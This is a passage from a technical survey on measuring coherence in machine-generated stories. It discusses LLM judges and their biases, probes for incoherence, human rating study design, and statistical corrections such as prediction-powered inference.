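The second is overlap with the nearest training text. A researcher can find the story in the corpus that is most similar to the output and calculate what share of the output's four-word sequences appears in it. This catches near-copies of stories that the classifier learned to label as real. A likelihood score might not distinguish these copies from ordinary stories in the same style.

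The researcher then pairs each output of one generator with an output of the other that has nearly the same likelihood and overlap, and compares the classifier's scores within each pair. Before looking at the scores, the researcher should ideally decide how close a match must be.

In the original example, only model B's conventional stories would have matches among model A's. These average 0.90 against 0.77 for model A, so B leads by 0.13 on matched outputs, although it trails by 0.16 overall. The reversal shows that A's lead came from writing more typical stories. The comparison leaves out the unusual half of B's output, so a report of the result should include the share of unmatched outputs. This check can't compare two generators that have almost no equally typical outputs.

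If A had kept its lead, typicality as measured here wouldn't explain it. The lead could have come from better coherence or from a convention that neither measure detects, such as a preference for chronological order.

Matching on likelihood can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, because incoherence makes a text less likely. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, the average perplexity of the critical sentence under a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6.3 to 11.7 when a character acted against an established trait. A conventional story with a contradiction could therefore be as likely as a coherent but unusual one. Comparing the two would judge the first story's generator too harshly if its other outputs were coherent, or too leniently if they weren't.

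One remedy is to calculate the likelihood of each sentence without the text before it. A contradiction between two sentences then does not change the measure, but a sentence about rent paid in moths still counts as unusual.

### How well language models notice incoherence

This check assumes that an LLM judge can recognise an incoherent story. The December 2025 study of Mary the vegetarian tested this on six open models with 25 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair contain the same sentence, but it clashes with the earlier text in only one of them. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans, which is incoherent only in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant.

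The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate the coherent versions of the stories from the incoherent ones. They kept both versions of each story together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a story's subject. They also asked the models directly about coherence, using 30 prompt variants per story. The table gives the percentage of stories that each method classified correctly.

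| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

On a seven-point scale, the best model's average ratings for coherent and incoherent stories differed by 1.66 points. The gap was under one point for four of the six models, and Qwen2.5 7B rated both kinds of story about 6.6. Asking for a true-or-false answer didn't help. The two reasoning models, which generate written reasoning before answering, did not do reliably better and sometimes flagged faults where there were none. For example, one model's output described a character exercising before and after his walks as a bit odd.

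The probes at the critical sentence had an unfair advantage, since the researchers trained them on labelled examples and supplied the sentence's location. But the probes at the end of the story were also trained on labelled examples, and they did worse. The information may be harder to extract by the time a model gives its rating.

The probes may also have detected surprise instead of incoherence. The researchers note that their stories can't rule this out, because the incoherent event is always the less expected one. A judge that relied on surprise would mark down unusual stories, much as a biased classifier does.

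The six models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026. A newer model did better in an appendix to the paper on CHORD, the metric that compares a language model's internal representations of generated and human text. Liu and colleagues built two judges on Qwen3.5-27B, which CHORD also uses. One rates a passage from 0 to 10. The other adapts G-Eval, a method in which the model follows written evaluation steps. Its score is the average of the possible ratings, 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The table shows how far the average score for 500 edited passages moved, in units of the ordinary variation between samples of human text.

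| Change to the passages | Direct judge | G-Eval | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 |
| Cause reversed | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Topic drift | 16.9 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences reordered | 28.1 | 41.4 | 358 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage in their most severe form. This is compatible with the weak ratings in the earlier study, because averaging over hundreds of passages can reveal a difference that is too small to identify any single damaged passage.

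CHORD responded more strongly than the judges to every kind of damage, but that doesn't make it the better measure of coherence. Harmless paraphrase changed CHORD's score by six units and hardly changed the judges' scores. A strong response also doesn't show whether the score agrees with readers.

When Liu and colleagues used the direct judge to rate whole generators, it produced the same broad order as CHORD, with human text first, then GPT-2, then diffusion and flow models. The two methods disagreed about LangFlow, a flow model. CHORD ranked it above the diffusion models SEDD and MDLM, but the judge ranked it last, with an average of 0.52 out of 10 against 0.85 for SEDD and 0.83 for MDLM. Both methods use the same pretrained model, so their agreement on the broad order isn't independent confirmation, and their disagreement must come from how they use that model. Human text averaged only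 3.96, so a generator's rating would be hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

### Judges that favour their own text or predictable text

The formula that Franca and Tong used for perplexity implies that metrics based directly on likelihood somewhat favor text from their own model. A generator's score gets worse as its text departs from the scoring model's, and this penalty is zero when the generator is the scoring model. The scoring model's own text still might not rank first, because another generator could score better by writing very repetitive text.

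*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* was an early systematic test of this preference. It used 20 evaluators from six model families to score summaries of 500 articles from each of two collections. Evaluators tended to inflate the scores of summaries from their own underlying model, especially when the size and fine-tuning also matched. The effect was stronger when they scored summaries against the article than when they used a human-written reference summary.

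The T5 evaluators tended to score T5's summaries higher, and the BART evaluators scored BART's higher, but human ratings gave little support for these preferences. Experts rated summaries of 100 articles on coherence and three other qualities, and the average was 4.57 out of 5 for BART and 4.52 for T5. No evaluator's scores had a rank correlation above 0.32 with the experts' coherence ratings. The human-rated sample was small, and these models are now old.

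The 2026 CHORD paper shows how strongly perplexity can favor predictable text. Under GPT-2-large, human web text had a perplexity of 18.9, text from GPT-2-medium 10.1, and GPT-2-large's own text 6.7. If low perplexity meant high quality, both GPT-2 models would write better than people. LangFlow's text had a perplexity of 19.0, almost the same as human text, but the LLM judge rated it the least coherent of all.

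Prompted judges give a rating instead of a likelihood, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The evidence from them is also more mixed. Chhun and colleagues had two language models, Beluga-13B and Mistral-7B, rate stories on six qualities, using prompts and human stories from WritingPrompts. The table gives the average coherence ratings out of 5.

| Stories written by | Beluga-13B as judge | Mistral-7B as judge |
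|---|---|---|
| People | 3.55 | 3.50 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Llama-30B | 4.38 | 4.29 |
| Beluga-13B | 4.10 | 4.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.25 | 4.22 |
| Llama-7B | 4.24 | 4.14 |
| GPT-2 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| HINT | 1.31 | 2.13 |

Neither judge ranked its own stories first, and Beluga-13B rated its own below those of the other four recent models. But both judges rated the stories from all five recent models above the human ones. The judges might both favor text from language models in general, or the models' short stories might really have been more coherent than these human ones.

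Chhun and colleagues suggest that the larger models did well partly because their output is closer to their training data, such as novels. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how easily a test could detect known books in each model's training data, not how closely the model's stories resembled those books. Mistral-7B scored lowest on that test, but its stories received higher ratings than Beluga-13B's.

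The ratings of HINT are a rough example of checking a classifier with unrelated judges. HINT's relatedness classifier scored it above both GPT-2 and people on ROCStories. These judges scored it below GPT-2 and far below people, but they rated stories written for WritingPrompts, so the result doesn't show that the ROCStories ranking was wrong.

### Moderate agreement on texts, better agreement on systems

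A judge can be unreliable on single texts and still rank systems fairly well. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) tested AI coding agents that had to solve software problems by talking to a simulated user. They used Gemma 4, a Google model, to rate the coherence of each dialogue from 1 to 3. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Mistral and the Qwen family, so the judge wasn't rating its own text.

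To test the judge, King and Flanigan collected human ratings of 360 dialogues, 30 for each of 12 systems. The judge agreed only moderately with these ratings, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The judge still ranked pairs of systems correctly 84.3% of the time.

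Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose the judge's rating equals the readers' rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7. If two dialogues differ by 0.4 points, the judge puts them in the right order only 66% of the time. If two systems differ by 0.4 on average over 30 dialogues each, most of the error cancels, and the judge gets the order right about 99% of the time.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. If the judge also gives the worse system a bonus of 0.5, perhaps because its text is more conventional, the better system appears to be 0.1 points behind. With 30 dialogues per system, the judge ranks the two correctly 29% of the time. With 1,000 per system, it does so less than 0.1% of the time, because the larger sample reduces the random error but not the bias.

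The 84.3% figure also leaves out the hardest comparisons. King and Flanigan counted only the 51 pairs of systems, out of a possible 66, whose human ratings differed significantly, and the judge ranked 8 of those 51 incorrectly. It was more accurate on naturalness, with a kappa of 0.70 and all 42 such pairs ranked correctly. These conversations were about code, and a judge of stories might be more or less accurate.

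Chhun and colleagues found a similar pattern with stories. Averaged over the six qualities, Beluga-13B's scores correlated with readers' scores at 0.25 for individual stories and 0.70 for generators' average scores. A single reader's scores correlated with the readers' average at 0.73 for generators, but this figure is slightly inflated because the average includes that reader.

### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

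Agreement between LLM judges is much cheaper to obtain than agreement with readers, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose two judges both score a text as coherence, C, plus the same bonus for conventional text, B, plus their own random errors. If C and B are independent with a variance of 1 each, and each judge's error has a variance of 0.25, the correlation between the judges is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.89

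Each judge correlates with C at only 0.67. If the generators improve until the variance of C is 0.25, the judges still correlate with each other at 0.83, but their correlation with C falls to 0.41. So the judges can still agree closely after losing much of their ability to compare coherence.

Running the same judge repeatedly is even weaker evidence, because it can consistently make the same mistake. When Beluga-13B rated each story's coherence three times, the reliability of its ratings was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for three human raters.

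The two judges that rated recent models' stories above human ones had both been trained further on similar collections of answers written by language models, so they may share preferences. Chhun and colleagues had checked these judges against readers' ratings of an older set of stories, but no readers rated the stories from the five recent models. The judges' agreement therefore can't establish that readers would find those stories more coherent than the human ones. Readers may also have some preference for conventional text themselves.

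## Checking and correcting the ranking with human ratings

Readers' ratings are the natural check on a ranking when automatic judges disagree about it. Researchers can also use these ratings to test whether a classifier gives lower scores to unusual stories that readers find coherent, and to correct the classifier's averages. Both uses depend on how carefully the readers read and whether they too favour familiar stories.

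### A rating study that could detect the bias

Suppose readers compare pairs of whole stories, each pair written for the same prompt by two different generators. They see the stories in random order, without knowing the sources, and say which is more coherent or call it a tie. Then they say whether each story is coherent on its own. Comparing the stories helps readers notice small differences. The researcher records the yes-or-no answers as ratings of 1 and 0, and can compare these with the classifier's scores.

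The wording of the coherence question matters. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) told raters to ignore grammar and spelling, and to treat a text as coherent if it was easy to understand, well organised and free of details that didn't support its main point. Ignoring grammar helps, but the rest of the definition could count against a story that digresses or takes effort to follow. *The Next Chapter* (2023) used a plainer question, "How well do the sentences in the story fit together?", and had raters judge enjoyment and common sense separately. The common-sense ratings shouldn't count towards coherence here, because a story in which someone pays rent in moths can be coherent without obeying common sense.

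Asking readers separately about liking and familiarity lets them record that a story is strange somewhere other than in its coherence score. For *In BLOOM* (2023), reviewers scored machine-written song lyrics separately for coherence, creativity and liking, and said whether they thought they had seen the lyrics before. They also had to write a short summary, which was meant to encourage close reading.

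A random sample might contain very few unusual stories, so the researcher can instead group each generator's outputs by how typical they are of the training corpus and sample from every group. The sample should also include human-written stories, both from the corpus and from elsewhere. Without them, the researcher can't tell whether a generator that outscores human writers deserves its higher score. HINT's readers never compared generated stories with human-written ones.

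Several readers should rate at least some of the stories, so that the researcher can report how well they agree. But adding stories makes the estimate of a generator's average rating more precise than adding readers per story does. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that, for overall summary quality, the variance between raters of the same text was about as large as the variance in quality between texts. If that held for stories, rating 600 stories once each would give an average with half the variance of rating 200 stories three times each. A reasonable compromise is one rating for most stories and three or more for a random subset.

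The bias would appear as a gap between readers and classifier that widens as stories become less typical. In the constructed example, where half of model B's stories are unusual, accurate readers would produce this result:

| Model B's stories | Readers' average | Classifier's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unusual | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

A classifier that was simply too strict with all coherent stories would have about the same gap in both rows.

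The gap can also vary for a harmless reason. Even on conventional stories, this classifier scores coherent ones 0.06 too low and incoherent ones 0.11 too high, so the average gap depends on how many of the stories are coherent. The researcher should therefore compare typical and unusual stories that readers rated equally. A statistical model can do this for all the stories at once. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe an LLM judge's underlying score as

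judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

where the feature might be length or sentiment. If γ differs significantly from zero, the judge responds to the feature in a way that readers don't. For a coherence classifier, the feature would be typicality, and a clearly positive γ would be evidence of the bias.

### Adding the average error back

Readers can't rate every output, but the classifier can score every output, and a rated sample shows how far off its scores are on average. The correction is

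corrected average = (average score of all outputs) + (average of rating − score in the rated sample)

Let M be the classifier's average score over all outputs, and let H be the average rating readers would give if they rated every output. If the researcher chooses the sample at random, every output has the same chance of being in it, so the sample's average of rating minus score has an expected value of H − M. Adding M gives an estimate whose expected value is H, the quantity the researcher wants.

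The derivation doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. A poor classifier makes the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it. But the sample must be random, and the researcher must not have used the same ratings to train or adjust the classifier.

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Chaganty and colleagues applied a close relative to text generation in 2018. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. For an average, their 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

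1.96 × √[var(rating − score)/n + var(score)/N]

where n is the number of rated outputs and N the number with only a score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers the case where ratings and scores are both 0 or 1, and proves that the correction is unbiased at any sample size, however small.

Applied to models A and B, with 200 rated outputs each and readers who judge every story correctly, the correction reverses the ranking:

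| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's average | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Expected correction | +0.03 | +0.34 |
| Corrected average | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Standard error of the correction | 0.005 | 0.022 |

The corrected averages match the true shares of coherent stories, 80% and 95%. Model B leads by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.19. These figures assume that the classifier has scored enough outputs to make its average practically exact. With only 1,000 scored outputs per model, the standard errors of the corrected averages would be about 0.012 and 0.024, and Model B would still clearly rank first.

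### Each generator needs its own correction

Estimating one correction from both models' outputs together could require fewer human ratings, but it can't fix the ranking, because adding the same number to both averages never changes their order. In the example, the pooled correction would be about +0.19, which would put model A at 0.96 and model B at 0.79, so the less coherent model would still rank first. The ranking is wrong because the classifier's error differs so much between the models, and a pooled correction doesn't remove that difference.

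A shared correction of another kind can make a comparison worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a formula that uses a judge's error rates:

true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. A researcher who assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same for every model can estimate them once and reuse them. But when the judge is poor, the formula's denominator is small, so it magnifies any error in that assumption.

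Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two LLM judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions, and both graded Qwen's much more accurately. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
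| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result look more decisive. The separate corrections, a refined version of the additive method, put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. So separate samples are necessary, but they don't make a very poor judge trustworthy. The test used questions with known answers, but errors in judging coherence might vary more or less between generators. Chaganty and colleagues also say that, in their experience, learned metrics "have trouble generalizing to different systems".

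### Rating more of the unusual stories

The simple correction needs a random sample, but the rating study deliberately includes extra unusual stories. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* by calculating a separate corrected average for each group of outputs and weighting each average by that group's share of all outputs.

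Without the weights, the corrected average can exceed the maximum score of 1. Suppose a third generator has the same 95% coherence as model B, but only 10% of its stories are unusual, and its average score is 0.84. If half of the rated stories are unusual, the unweighted correction is 0.34, which raises the average to 1.18. Weighting the gap of 0.05 by 90% and the gap of 0.63 by 10% gives a correction of 0.11 and the correct average of 0.95.

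Dividing the outputs into groups also makes the result more precise when the classifier's error differs between groups. For model B, 100 ratings of conventional stories and 100 of unusual ones would reduce the standard error from 0.022 to about 0.008. Most of the variation in the classifier's errors on B's stories is between the two kinds of story, and sampling each kind separately removes that variation from the standard error.

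Sorting by the classifier's own score, a more common approach, is riskier with this bias. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of combining scores with human labels on preference data and on 19 question-answering systems. They found that shifting human ratings away from outputs with confident scores can increase the error if human judgements of those outputs vary. A biased coherence classifier may well give a low score to every story about moths, whether or not it makes sense. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simple procedure that assigns ratings to each score group in proportion to its size and averages them with the same weights.

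They also found that more accurate estimates for each system do not always make it easier to pick the best one. Rankings depend on the errors in the estimated differences between systems, so a researcher who wants a ranking should test how well the method ranks systems.

### How many ratings a classifier saves

In the constructed example, adding the classifier to the human ratings makes the estimate for model A more precise but the estimate for model B less precise. With 200 ratings and no classifier, the standard errors would be 0.028 for A and 0.015 for B. Using the classifier's scores and correcting them with the ratings reduces A's standard error to 0.005 but raises B's to 0.022, because B's scores are so far from the ratings.

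*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by giving the classifier only as much weight, λ, as its scores deserve:

estimate = (average rating in sample) + λ × (average score of all outputs − average score in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 uses the ratings alone. For model B, the best λ is about 0.26, which reduces the standard error to 0.014, slightly lower than with the ratings alone.

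Real savings have been small. Chaganty and colleagues needed only 7% to 13% fewer human judgements with the automatic metrics of 2018. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could do better in the worst case. The share of ratings saved is

ρ²/(1 + r)

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement, and r is the variance between raters divided by the variance between texts. With r = 1, even a perfect metric would save only half of the ratings.

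Coherence classifiers may save even less. Each generator needs its own correction, so the saving depends on how well the classifier's scores correlate with readers' ratings within a single generator's output. In the OpenMEVA tests, that correlation was between 0.10 and 0.32 for UNION on ROCStories. If r is 1, the saving is roughly 0.5% to 5%, so a researcher loses almost nothing by reporting the human average alone. The correction would be more useful with a metric whose scores match readers' ratings of individual stories more closely.

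### How reliable readers are

The corrected average is only as good as the ratings, because H is defined by the ratings these readers would give all the outputs. If they skim, the corrected average will reflect any mistakes that causes in their ratings.

Doubts about untrained raters grew as generators became fluent. Evaluators for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) rated passages on a four-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely machine-generated, and explained their choices. This tests what readers notice rather than coherence, since a person can write a muddled story and a machine can write a clear one. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a 2021 finding that crowd workers tend to judge generated text more by its form than its content. It also cites Karpinska and colleagues (2021) as evidence that it took expert readers,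 such as English teachers, to distinguish human from machine text. Those findings are about older generators. Newer ones make fewer mistakes in form, so their remaining faults are likely to be in the content, which hurried readers check least.

Chaganty and colleagues first asked crowd workers about coherence but dropped the question because the workers couldn't reliably identify coherence errors in short summaries. Having workers edit the summaries was more successful. The relative variance between raters was about a third as large for the amount of editing as for ratings of overall quality.

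Reading one sentence at a time also seems to help raters agree. *COHESENTIA* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) used trained raters to judge 500 stories by GPT-3 in two ways. In one, raters read a whole story and gave it a coherence score. In the other, they read the story one sentence at a time, gave reasons for any sentence that didn't fit, and then scored the whole. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.66 with the first method and 0.86 with the second.

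Higher agreement doesn't guarantee that raters weigh faults sensibly. The final scores correlated at −0.81 with the number of cohesion faults, such as a badly connected sentence, and at −0.63 with the number of inconsistencies. Maimon and Tsarfaty conclude that raters attend more to form than to content. The evidence is suggestive at best, because cohesion faults were also the most common kind and included sentences that made no sense. Still, a rater who cares more about smooth connections than contradictions might score the story about Anna's puppy too highly.

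### A recent check based on 35 words

In Franca and Tong's study of generative perplexity, nine people compared anonymous excerpts from 12 trained generators and from real web text. They chose the more fluent, natural and coherent excerpt, or skipped the pair if they couldn't decide. Franca and Tong removed four flagged entries, which left 300 judgements, with 41 to 49 for each source. They turned these into Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points.

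Two generators, ELF-M and Plaid, rated higher than human writing, at 1,628 and 1,594 against 1,555. If these ratings reflected readers' preferences, readers would choose an ELF-M excerpt over a human one 60% of the time. But an LLM judge that read the full texts ranked human writing first by a wide margin.

Each excerpt was only the first 35 words of a text up to 1,024 tokens long, perhaps a twentieth of the whole, so readers couldn't see whether the ending contradicted the beginning or the topic drifted halfway through. Franca and Tong describe the comparison as "naturally blind" to long-range coherence. They also caution that the small number of judgements supports only broad tiers, so the human text's third place may be partly chance. Because a single question covered fluency, naturalness and coherence, we can't tell from the ratings which of these readers preferred in ELF-M's excerpts.

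The ratings are therefore a useful check on how a text sounds at the start, but a poor standard for correcting a coherence score.

### Readers may prefer typical text too

Even careful readers might share some of the classifier's bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that human preference data, which developers use to train language models, favours familiar text. The researchers who found this called it typicality bias and think it partly explains why trained models write less varied text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites typicality bias as a root cause of models' tendency to settle on a narrow range of safe outputs.

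This evidence is about which text people prefer, not whether the text is coherent. The two judgements can move in opposite directions. Readers found the retold stories in *NAREOR* more interesting but slightly less coherent. But a reader who feels vaguely uneasy about an odd story might easily report the feeling as a lack of coherence, especially when no other question in the study lets them record it.

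The correction can't remove such a bias, because it treats the readers' answers as correct. But we can calculate how strong the bias would have to be to change the result. If readers wrongly rejected 10% of model B's coherent unusual stories, its corrected average would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. They would have to wrongly reject about 32% to put B below model A's 0.80. So the reversed ranking in the example would still hold if readers moderately preferred familiar stories, but a lead of only 0.02 might not.

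A researcher can measure readers' bias toward familiar content with stories that have the same logic but different content, such as the versions in which Tom pays his rent in cash or in moths. If readers call the moth version incoherent more often, the difference is an estimate of that bias. Different readers should judge the two versions, since anyone who saw both would probably guess the purpose.

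Other features of a text could mislead readers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that people are more likely to believe a confident statement, and that complex language makes a writer seem more knowledgeable. Asking raters to mark specific errors instead of giving an overall score may not remove these influences, because marking errors also relies on human judgement.

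### Expert readers and questions about contradictions

Experienced readers should be better at judging coherence separately from surface features. Three English teachers who rated stories for *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) said they judged coherence by asking whether the sentences followed a logical sequence and the story made sense. They needed five to ten stories to settle on a standard, so a study should start with about ten practice stories whose ratings don't count.

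Each teacher took 6 to 10 hours to rate 400 stories. At that rate, three experts could each rate 200 outputs from each of two generators in 18 to 30 hours in total, which is practical for a final comparison but not for every version of a model during development. The teachers averaged about 1 to 1.5 minutes per story, so they probably read fairly quickly. They may also still prefer familiar stories despite their expertise, since they have their own ideas of how a story should go.

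Another approach avoids asking about coherence at all. Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, ask readers yes-or-no questions about a story and measure how much they disagree. Their reasoning is that readers of a coherent story form similar pictures of its events, while readers of an incoherent one have to guess. If a share p of readers answers yes, the disagreement is

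H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 when nine in ten do, and 1 when readers split evenly. The story's score is the average over all its questions, and lower is better.

Such questions could be fairer to unusual stories. Readers of the lighthouse story can agree that the keeper still owes his rent for March, even if they find the currency strange. Readers of Anna's story might well disagree about whether her family brought a dog home from the shelter.

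The researchers tested the method with 180 participants, using human-written stories and deliberately damaged versions of them. The damaged stories produced more disagreement on average, but the paper reports no significance test.

Some of the questions could bring the bias back. One template asks whether a description is plausible in the story's setting, with the example of an "otherworldly" dog in a story about the Second World War. Readers may disagree about that because the dog is unusual, even if the story is consistent.

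Measuring only disagreement can also miss obvious faults. If every reader agrees that the puppy on Anna's bed contradicts the empty shelter, the disagreement is zero, and the story gets the best possible coherence score on that question. For such questions, it would be better to count how many readers found a contradiction. Someone also has to write questions that cover the places where a story might go wrong, without knowing which generator wrote it. Castricato and colleagues used stories of at most ten sentences, and they expect longer ones to need substantially more questions.
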